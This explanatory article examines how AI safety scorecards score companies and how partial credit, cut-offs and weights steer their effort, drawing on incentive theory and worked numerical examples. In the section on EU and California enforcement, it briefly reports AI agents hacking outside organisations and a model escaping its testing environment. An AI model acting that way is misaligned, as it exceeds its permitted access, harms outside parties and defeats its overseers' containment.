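# How scoring rules in AI safety scorecards shape what companies do

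## What AI safety scorecards are and who acts on them

An AI safety scorecard is a published assessment that turns evidence about a company's safety practices into points, percentages or grades. Scorecards cover companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The practices range from testing a model for dangerous abilities before release to protecting employees who report problems. Nonprofits, university researchers and one individual have produced the main scorecards, which have no legal force. But the European Union and California now legally require some of the practices that scorecards reward, and companies that fall short risk fines.

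A company that wants a higher score can make its systems safer, write a fuller account of what it already does, or engage in gaming, which means raising a score without improving what the scorers set out to measure. How the points add up affects which of these is easiest.

### The main scorecards

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI), assesses nine companies on 37 items in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. FLI's staff collect company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports, and they send each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered in 2026. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain,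 and FLI averages the grades. FLI cannot check the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent members of the grading panel share its concerns.

In the Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+.

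SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only the policies in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 51%, so many of the points companies missed were for things that at least one competitor had already promised to do. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to FLI.

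*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. A company can score well by being open about a model that is not especially safe. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the index and ask companies to report on 100 items covering matters such as training data, the model itself and its use after release. If a company declines, the team gathers the information itself, as it did for six of the thirteen companies in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last at 14. The mean was 41, down 17 points in a year, but the team had also made several items harder, so the drop does not measure growing secrecy alone.

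The last of the four, AI Lab Watch (2025), is a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman used public information to score seven companies on what they were doing to avert catastrophe. In July 2025 the scores ranged from 1% for DeepSeek to 27% for Anthropic, with Google DeepMind at 21% and OpenAI at 17%. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When one reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced that he had stopped maintaining the site, but FLI still uses his record of the companies' safety research as evidence in its existential safety domain.

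A 34% from SaferAI measures a company against a benchmark that SaferAI chose. It has no fixed relation to a C+ from FLI or to the probability that a model causes harm. The scorecards also cover different companies, and IBM, which is far ahead on transparency, does not appear in FLI's ranking or AI Lab Watch's.

### Safety frameworks and the laws that require them

SaferAI rates safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks also make up one of FLI's six domains. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI a preparedness framework, and Google DeepMind a frontier safety framework. Leading developers pledged to write such frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and twelve companies had published one by the time of SaferAI's 2025 study.

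In most frameworks, the company's central promise is to require stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability. For example, the threshold might be a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model has reached that level, the company must have particular protections working, perhaps filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). Stelling and colleagues think the company should commit in advance to pausing development or release if it cannot get these protections working. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists administrative parts that frameworks tend to share, such as a timetable for testing, internal and external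 oversight, and a procedure for revising the policy. Frameworks still differ a good deal. METR notes that those of Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophe.

These documents began as voluntary statements. In Europe they now serve as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and further duties on the few whose models pose "systemic risk". Independent experts drafted *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the European Commission describes on its page for the Code as a voluntary tool for showing that a provider meets those duties. A provider that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the chapter's criteria. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,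 Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must still demonstrate compliance by other means.

Some of the Code's requirements are quite specific. One measure requires a provider to assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in its framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) breaks this measure down into a detailed checklist.

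The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. From that date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it could demand information, get access to models, issue orders to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment.

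California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must also cover models that they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Fining companies for violating their own frameworks gives them some reason to promise little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check it. A year after the law passed, the report still treats basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

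New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. The Californian law did not cover the 2026 hack by an OpenAI system, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, and State Senator Scott Wiener thinks the narrowing was a mistake.

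### Four parts of a scoring rule

A scoring rule is the full procedure for turning evidence into a final score. (This differs from a "proper scoring rule" in forecasting, which is a way of grading predictions.) Four components matter most in the scorecards and laws above.

- Partial credit means points that rise, in steps or smoothly, with how far a company meets an item. If an item asks for tests of four dangerous abilities and a company runs two, it might earn half the points. SaferAI's percentages work on this principle.
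- A cut-off is a value at which the result, or its consequences, change abruptly. On FLI's scale a C+ stands at 2.3, and OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C.
- An all-or-nothing item earns full points or none. One item in the Transparency Index concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect training text from the internet. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that a company wins the point by disclosing the crawler's name and how website owners can opt out. A minimum requirement is stricter, because other points cannot make up for missing it: a developer within the scope of SB 53 cannot offset an unpublished framework with excellent testing.
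- A weight is the share of the final score that an item or group of items decides. AI Lab Watch gave risk assessment 27% and planning 6%, so ten extra points in risk assessment added 2.7 to a company's total and ten in planning added 0.6.

Real scoring rules combine partial credit, weighting and cut-offs. For example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) panel can give partial credit within a domain and decide how much weight to give each item. A set of cut-offs then converts the averaged result to a letter grade.

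### Who acts on a score

A grade can hurt a company only if somebody whose opinion matters to it reacts. Grades reach these people most visibly through the press. Future of Life Institute staff list the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *Nature* and Reuters among the outlets that covered the Winter 2025 edition of the Index. The press reports the headline results. In July 2026, for example, Axios reported letter grades and changes of rank, such as Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth, but left out the grades for individual domains.

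*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) recommended the Index to business readers as a benchmark of how well a vendor governs itself, but warned that it does not certify how safely any one model performs in use. A purchasing department could refuse suppliers below a certain grade. Mistral, which ranked last, disputes the basis of the comparison, telling Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves, because those customers add the safety controls their own setting requires.

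The argument for the remaining routes is mostly about what could happen. Stelling and colleagues expect investors to use assessments to judge their exposure to AI risks, and regulators to use them to check whether frameworks comply with the law and where new rules are needed. They also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Hiring is a plausible source of pressure, since a researcher with several offers can count a failing grade against an employer. FLI has tied its scorecard to regulation more directly. Its 2026 grading sheets list the provisions of the EU Code and the American state laws relevant to each domain, as background for reviewers that doesn't determine any grade.

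Employees who want a stronger policy can also use a scorecard to point to a competitor that has one, which weakens the objection that the idea is impractical. Item-level scores are far more useful for this than a letter grade. FLI also publishes recommendations for each company and says that companies can follow them to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort". Some are modest, but others would shift authority within the company, such as the recommendation that OpenAI's leadership give up its power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the article gives no example of a decision that changed.

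Which part of the scoring rule affects a company therefore depends on who acts on the scorecard. Newspapers and buyers put pressure on companies over grades and ranks, where a few hundredths of a point can matter a great deal or not at all. Regulators and staff are more likely to look at single items, where partial credit and minimum requirements apply.

### Ratings in other fields

AI scorecards are only a few years old and cover perhaps a dozen companies at a time, which is too little data for much statistical study. Three older kinds of rating offer more evidence. In each, outsiders reduce a complicated organisation to a few symbols, the organisation knows at least roughly how it is scored, and researchers have had decades to study how it responds.

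ESG ratings, which score a firm's environmental, social and governance record, resemble AI scorecards most closely, because their raters also depend heavily on what firms disclose and must weigh unlike things against each other. But ESG raters sell their scores mainly to investors, whereas AI scorecards are free to read and their publishers answer to donors, universities or no particular group.

Unlike AI safety scorers, hospital raters can count many comparable outcomes, such as deaths, infections and readmissions, from patient and billing records. Hospitals can somewhat influence those counts, by choosing their patients or recording illnesses differently, but the outcomes have at least occurred. Nobody has yet seen most of the severe harms that AI safety frameworks address, so scorers rely on documents, test results and the companies' own answers.

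Credit ratings grade how likely a company or government is to repay its debts, and they differ from AI safety scorecards in how much money depends on the score. A downgrade can directly raise a borrower's interest costs. If it takes the borrower below "investment grade", some funds can no longer hold its bonds. A D in the AI Safety Index has no comparable automatic financial consequence. Evidence from credit markets therefore shows how organisations behave when missing a cut-off is expensive, which is closer to the situation of an AI company facing a fine under the AI Act than one facing bad press.

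## How points turn into incentives

A company that wants a better score has to decide where to spend limited money and staff time. Economists have long studied how workers make the same decision when they are paid by a formula, and computer scientists have more recently studied how people make it when an algorithm grades them. Both groups use small mathematical models. The one below includes only effort, a score, a benefit and a cost, but we can use it to work out which items will attract effort and when that effort will also reduce risk.

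### The basic model

Number the items on a scorecard 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let xᵢ be the effort that the company puts into item i. The function fᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of the item's points that this effort earns, from 0 to 1. With wᵢ for the item's weight, the score S is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)

The company gets a benefit V(S) from its score S, perhaps through sales, easier hiring or avoided fines, and effort xᵢ on item i costs it cᵢ(xᵢ). It chooses its efforts to maximize V(S) − Σ cᵢ(xᵢ).

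A little more effort on item i raises the share of points earned at the rate fᵢ′ (a prime marks a rate of change). The score then rises by wᵢfᵢ′ and the benefit by V′wᵢfᵢ′, while costs rise by cᵢ′. More effort pays as long as the benefit grows faster than the cost, so the company stops where the two are equal:

V′(S) · wᵢ · fᵢ′(xᵢ) = cᵢ′(xᵢ)

If the budget runs out before that point, the company spends each dollar on the item with the highest benefit per dollar, V′wᵢfᵢ′/cᵢ′.

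Suppose a scorecard gives up to 20 points for test reports and up to 40 for security. A company's next unit of money could complete another 10% of the reports item, earning 2 points, or another 4% of the security item, earning 1.6. The company spends it on reports, although security has twice the weight. When the reports are nearly finished and another unit would complete only 7% of that item, it would earn 1.4 points there, so the company spends it on security instead.

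V′ is the same for every item, so it determines how much the company spends in total but not which item it prefers. Scorers don't choose V, which depends on how customers, recruits and regulators react. They do choose w and f, sometimes without thinking of them as incentives. For example, the Future of Life Institute's scorecard has four items in existential safety and ten in information sharing. If all six domains counted equally and reviewers gave the items within a domain equal weight, one existential safety item would decide 1/24 of the score and one information sharing item 1/60.

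These formulas don't include risk. The company's plan is also the safest one its resources allow if wᵢfᵢ′ is proportional, across all items, to the risk that a little more effort on each would remove. Otherwise, the company has an incentive to put its effort into whatever earns points with little effort.

At a cut-off V jumps, and on an all-or-nothing item f jumps from 0 to 1, so the company has to compare whole plans rather than slopes. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) worked out the best response to a single pass mark. If each further unit of effort costs the same, someone who falls short can do no better than put all their effort into the item with the highest ratio of points to cost, and only enough to pass. Someone who has already passed does nothing. If each further unit of effort on an item costs more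 than the last, the effort spreads over every item that contributes. When costs grow with the square of effort, an item with twice the ratio gets twice the effort. So a pass mark may produce a narrow or a broad response, depending on costs that the scorers probably can't see.

### Why straight-line rewards are hard to exploit

The simplest reward rises by the same amount for every unit of achievement, but for a time economic theory suggested that an employer could do much better. In his Nobel lecture, Bengt Holmstrom (2018) describes an example by James Mirrlees in which a worker chooses once how hard to work, and output equals that effort plus normally distributed luck. The employer can get as close as it likes to the ideal result by paying a fixed wage for any output above a low cut-off and punishing the worker very harshly for anything below it. A diligent worker almost never does that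 badly, so output below the cut-off is overwhelming evidence of slacking.

Holmstrom calls the example extremely unrealistic. The scheme works because the worker cannot react to how things are going. He contrasts this with a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she has already reached the target, or is far below it near the end of the month, she may push sales into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus.

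Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, include that freedom in their model. In a simple version, the agent either makes a sale or doesn't in each period, and chooses how hard to try after seeing all the results so far. The best contract then pays a base amount plus the same bonus for every sale, whenever it occurs, so the agent gains nothing by shifting sales between periods. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's dislike of risk does not change with wealth and that the cost of effort is financial. But the general reason for using a simple formula is that agents with many options can "undermine and exploit" complicated ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue that a rule that must work well in many circumstances can't be a complicated function of the results.

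AI companies are more like the salesperson than Mirrlees's worker, because scorecards appear in successive editions and a company can see how far it is from the next grade and time its publications accordingly. That favours points that accumulate steadily. But the publisher of a scorecard controls only S, whereas an employer controls the pay itself. If newspapers report letter grades and buyers look at ranks, V has steps even when the underlying score is linear.

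The 1987 result also rests on the assumption that the measured output is worth having. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that contracts rewarding something other than the employer's real objective generally misdirect effort, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. A linear reward doesn't fix this, because it gives the agent the same incentive to produce each additional unit of the wrong output.

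### Work that nobody can measure well

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. It opens with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

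In the model, the worker adjusts effort until the reward for a bit more of each task equals its cost, which is the stopping rule given above. But now the cost of one task can depend on how much of another the worker does. A teacher who has spent the afternoon on test practice finds it harder to prepare a good discussion. If the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all, the best reward for task 1 is

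a₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more of task 1 and task 2. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much of task 2 the worker gives up for each extra unit of task 1. Suppose task 1 is measured and worth 1 per unit, while task 2 is unmeasured and worth 2. If each extra unit of task 1 displaces 0.3 units of task 2, the best reward for task 1 is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 per unit, less than half of what the measured work is worth. If it displaces 0.5 units, the best reward is zero.

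When the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the formula gives a reward above B₁. The reward therefore depends heavily on whether scored and unscored safety work compete. They compete if researchers who would otherwise investigate a model's strange behaviour have to spend the month writing a report for a scorecard. They support each other if the company builds testing software to meet a scored item and its researchers then use it in their own investigations.

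Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme case of this argument, in which a homeowner hires a building contractor. The homeowner can check whether the job is finished on time but cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. If these unmeasured qualities are essential and the contractor can shift attention freely between them and speed, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time, because a bonus would draw all the contractor's attention to speed.

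The conclusion holds only if the contractor would do some careful work for a flat fee. If he did none, a bonus for punctuality would have no careful work to displace. Likewise, the case against scoring only what is easy to measure is strongest for a company that already does a lot of safety work nobody sees, and weak for one that does almost none.

Under the theory, an employer can also protect unmeasured work by weakening the reward for tasks that compete with it, or by restricting those tasks directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that such restrictions are most useful when performance is hardest to measure, which they give as one explanation for bureaucratic rules inside firms.

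A field experiment in Chinese factories supports the basic prediction, though only for some workers. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, gave workers bonuses for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality secretly. Workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat wage, who had previously had little reason to hurry. In the working paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) described a large rise in quantity and a sharp fall in quality in this group. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced slightly more, with no effect on quality. A factory worker's output is far easier to count than an AI company's safety work, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but is little help in estimating its size for scorecards.

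The same model can treat gaming as another task. Holmstrom considers a measure equal to e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is useful work and e₂ is manipulation that the employer doesn't value. Raising the reward for the measure increases both. He uses this to explain the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, where branch managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Holmstrom also thinks that BP's push for measurable exploration results was probably one cause of its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because small delays in repairs and safety checks are hard to observe. Increasing the reward for the badly measured part of a job doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it can make gaming worse, according to *Misaligned Agents* (2026).

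### When a score can pay for real work

Holmstrom and Milgrom ask how strongly to reward measured work. Computer scientists at Cornell have asked whether any scoring rule at all could make real work more attractive than gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, separate actions, which the evaluator can't see, from features, which it can. The person being evaluated has a fixed budget of effort and spends it on whichever actions produce the best score. (Charging a cost per unit of effort, as in the model above, leads to equivalent behaviour.)

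Their main example is a student with a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, while cheating on the test or copying homework raises only one. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Cheating is then the fastest way to raise the test mark, and copying the fastest way to raise the homework mark, but the teacher can still make studying the best choice by counting each mark for half the grade. An hour of studying then adds 2 to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. In this simple version, where every hour adds the same amount, studying remains the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counted for 80%, an hour of cheating would add 2.4 to the grade, more than an hour of studying.

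Now suppose that studying adds only 1 to each mark. The student can replace an hour of it with twenty minutes of cheating and twenty minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have twenty minutes left over. No weighting of the marks can make studying the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan generalize this into a test by calculating the least total effort needed to produce at least as much of every feature as one unit of the desired action does. If the answer is less than one unit, nobody who responds optimally will choose the desired action. If it is exactly one unit, no substitute takes less effort, and some set of weights will induce the desired action.

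They also proved that if any rule in a broad class can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. The class covers rules under which improving a feature never lowers the score and there is always some feature whose improvement raises it. So when the substitution test fails, a more complex formula from this class won't help. The scorers have to change the evidence, for instance by asking for test logs, which are harder to invent than a summary.

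This is a reason to build scorecards from several items that the same real work improves but that a company would have to fake separately. Thorough testing for dangerous abilities gives a company more to publish and helps it pass an outside audit, whereas polished writing helps only with publication. Overlap between items can also make gaming easier. All 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied concern the text of a safety framework, so one round of skilful drafting could raise scores on many of them at once.

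Kleinberg and Raghavan's class of rules excludes a simple pass mark, because improvement that falls short of the mark earns nothing. They left yes-or-no outcomes as an open question. Their model also assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features and that the people being evaluated are all alike. Scorers of AI companies don't know how hard it would be for each company to fake an item, and weights that make honest work the better choice for one company might not do so for another.

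In later work, Efthymiou and colleagues show that with a pass mark and constant costs, all effort goes into desirable work if the best desirable option offers more points per unit of cost than every undesirable one. They count some real improvements as undesirable, such as taking medication when a doctor would prefer a change of diet. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, looks for classification rules that penalise gaming and reward improvement when people can do both.

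### One company under five rules

A hypothetical company with a budget of 10 and four options can illustrate how much depends on the scoring rule alone. "Protection" here means securing the trained model against theft.

| Option | Cost | Risk reduction | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fuller test reports | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Outside audit | 4 | 6 | 1.50 |
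| Protection of the model | 8 | 14 | 1.75 |

Among plans that include only finished items, reports plus protection reduces risk the most, by 16, and uses the whole budget. The company cares only about its score and keeps any money that would not raise that score.

**Rule (a)** gives ten points for each finished item. The company buys the text, the reports and the audit. It scores 30, reduces risk by 9 and has 3 units of money left, too few to build the protection. The safest plan would have scored only 20. Equal points reverse the order of the options. The protection does the most for safety but earns 1.25 points per unit of cost, while the text earns 10.

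**Rule (b): partial credit in proportion to spending.** The company still starts with the three cheaper items, but the last 3 units of money now earn something. They pay for 3/8 of the protection and bring the score to 33.75. If partly built protection reduces risk in proportion, the total reduction is 14.25. If a thief can simply use the part that is still open, the reduction is 9, and the company has spent 3 units on points alone. (With proportional benefits, the best possible plan would be full protection plus half an audit, for a reduction of 17.)

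**Rule (c) rewards the company only for reaching 20 points.** Each finished item earns ten points, as in (a), but points above 20 don't increase the reward. The company buys the text and the reports, which reduces risk by 3. It spends 3 units of its budget and leaves 7 unused.

**Rule (d)** keeps the same cut-off but makes the protection compulsory. The company now needs the protection and one other item, and the cheapest is the text. It spends 9 and reduces risk by 15, close to the safest plan. But a company with a budget of 7 cannot afford the protection, so it cannot earn the reward and does nothing for the score. Under (a), it would have reduced risk by 9. If some companies have a budget of 10 and the rest have 7, rule (d) achieves a higher average reduction than (a) only when more than 60% have the larger budget. Naggita works on a version of this problem, which is how to set targets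 within people's reach so that they improve as much as possible.

Under **rule (e)**, points equal risk reduction. The company chooses the safest plan because it earns the most points. The rule fails if the scorers accept a written claim of protection that costs 1 to produce. The company then makes the claim, also buys the text, the reports and the audit, and scores 23 points while reducing risk by 9.

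| Rule | What the company does | Cost | Points | Risk reduction | Reduction with a budget of 7 | Reduction if a false claim of protection costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ten points per finished item | Text, reports, audit | 7 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| (b) Partial credit by spending | Text, reports, audit, 3/8 of protection | 10 | 33.75 | 14.25, or 9 if partial protection is worthless | 9 | 9 |
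| (c) Reward at 20 points | Text, reports | 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (d) Reward at 20 points, protection compulsory | Text, protection | 9 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| (e) Points equal to risk reduction | Reports, protection | 10 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 9 |

The last column again uses a budget of 10. A false claim does no harm under rule (a), because the company would not have built the protection anyway. It does the most harm under (d), where the company's cheapest way to earn the reward becomes writing two documents that cost 2 in total. The effect of a compulsory item therefore depends heavily on whether anyone checks it.

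### What the example assumes

The results in the table hold only if the reward is worth the cost. Reaching 20 points has to be worth more than 3 to the company under rule (c), and more than 9 under (d). A reward worth 5 would lead to a reduction of 3 under (c) and none under (d), even from the company that could afford the protection. Similarly, under rule (a), if ten points are worth only 3, the company pays for the text and the reports but skips the audit. Nobody has good figures for what an AI company gains from a higher score.

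The invented company also has no other reason to be safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one such reason. Businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one, and competition among those businesses generally increases the provider's investment in safety. Such a motive could change the results. Suppose the company values each unit of risk reduction as much as k points. Under rule (a), leaving aside the money that the cheaper plan saves, it prefers the safest plan when 20 + 16k is greater than 30 + 9k, which means k must exceed 10/7, or about 1.4. The company might also do useful work under (d) with a budget of 7, even though it could not earn the reward.

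Under rule (e), scorers must estimate how much risk each option removes. Nobody can measure this precisely for the severe harms at issue, but scorers don't need an exact figure. If the other points stay the same, the company chooses reports plus protection as long as the protection earns more than 7 points, half its true value. If scorers gave the protection only 6, the company would go back to choosing the text, the reports and the audit.

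Adding up the reductions treats all risk as one quantity, so enough reporting could make up for a stolen model. It also ignores how items depend on each other. For example, an audit may achieve little if the company has kept no proper test records. This would not change the main results, because the company never buys the audit without the reports.

Finally, the company decides alone and gains the same amount from a given score whatever its competitors do. But if customers compare companies by rank, the value of ten more points depends on how close the next company is. Two rivals might then both pay for the same new documents and stay in the same order.

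## Partial credit

Under rule (b) in the example above, the company spent its last 3 units of money on an unfinished protection because partial work still earned points. Real scorecards usually give partial credit in steps, and SaferAI has published the most detailed set of steps. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 items, for a total of 780 scores, and combined the scores into weighted averages.

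### SaferAI's seven levels

Each score takes one of seven values.

| Score | What the framework contains on the item | Gain over the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention | |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail | 10 |
| 25% | Limited information and some sign that the company has begun to think about how to do it | 15 |
| 50% | A structured approach and partial implementation, with important gaps | 25 |
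| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps | 25 |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail on a mature approach, including unusual cases | 15 |
| 100% | Exemplary treatment of every aspect | 10 |

One item measures how well a company describes its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is willing to accept. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Amazon got 25% because its capability thresholds imply a risk tolerance, though it never mentions one. xAI got 50% because it gave figures for misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for losing control of an AI system. Meta got 75%, the highest score on this item, for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each field of risk. Scores above 75% are rare. On other items, Amazon got 90% for nearly three pages on its security measures, including the encryption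 standards it uses, and Anthropic got 100% for specifying how often it tests its models, in terms of both time and growth in computing power.

The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think graders need more precision to distinguish a minimal mention from no mention than to distinguish two middling answers. The smaller steps also limit the reward for a token sentence. With even steps of 25, a grader would have to give such a sentence either nothing or a quarter of the points.

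A framework that says "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that says "we will" take it. Frameworks are partly meant to let staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a danger appears, and nobody can hold a company to something it only said it "may" do. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. The August version dropped this commitment and said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. SaferAI lowered xAI's scores on several items as a result. Both versions could have passed a yes-or-no item on whether the framework mentions outside testers. But SaferAI has no fixed deduction for a "may", so graders decide how many levels to deduct.

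Where a company can reach the same goal in two ways, SaferAI sometimes counts only the higher result. On security, it gives 60% weight to a company's description of its measures and 40% to its proof that they are sufficient. Amazon scored 90% and 50% on these, which gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. The alternative is strong verification by an outside party, where Amazon scored 0%. Counting only the higher result is fair to a company that relies on outside experts, but it gives Amazon little reason to hire them. Raising its score for outside verification to 10%, 25% or 50% would add nothing, and raising it to 75% would improve the security result by one point.

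### A sentence on everything

The total is a weighted average, so a framework with the same score on every item gets that score overall, whatever the weights. The table compares three such hypothetical frameworks with the real ones.

| Framework | Total |
|---|---|
| *Every item at 50%* | 50% |
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| *Every item at 25%* | 25% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
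| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| *Every item at 10%* | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

A company that barely mentioned all 65 items would tie with Naver, a South Korean internet company, and beat Cohere. A company that gave limited information on all of them would beat everyone except Anthropic and OpenAI. (The appendix to SaferAI's paper, where some totals differ by a point, puts the Emirati company G42 at 25%, which would make third place a tie.)

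Depth on a few items earns much less than a bare mention of every item. If all items had equal weight, mentioning every item would earn as much as perfect scores on six and a half of them. Raising five items from 25% to 75% would add only 3.8 points to the total, though it takes well-developed practices and a detailed account of each.

Amazon scored 0% on more than two dozen items, which together make up nearly two-fifths of the total weight. If one sentence on each item were enough to score 10% on it, Amazon's total would rise from 18% to about 22%, putting it ahead of Google DeepMind.

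These figures describe the scale, not what any company has done. Most of the twelve frameworks still had many zeros when SaferAI scored them, so nobody had followed this strategy very far. It would also be harder to follow on some items than on others. A company can mention unknown risks in a sentence, but to get even 25% for an executive risk officer it probably has to give somebody the job, as Cohere did when its chief executive delegated authority over risk to the chief scientist. California's fines for companies that violate their own frameworks would do little to discourage bare mentions, because a company can hardly violate a sentence vague enough to score 10%.

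### Moving Amazon up one level

In one item, SaferAI rates whether a company will stop work on a model if it cannot get the required safeguards working. For full marks, the company must promise to pause development or deployment until the safeguards work, and explain both how it would pause development before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

Amazon got 25%. It promises not to deploy a model that has crossed a capability threshold until suitable safeguards are in place, but it does not promise to stop developing the model. Some passages rule out only public deployment, so Amazon's own staff might still be able to use the model.

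The next level is 50%, which Anthropic reached by promising to pause the training of more capable models and mentioning withdrawal as a last resort. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring. Amazon could plausibly reach 50% by extending its promise to cover development and internal use. The item counts for 3.25% of the total score (25% × 65% × 20%), so the extra 25 points would raise Amazon's total by about 0.8 points.

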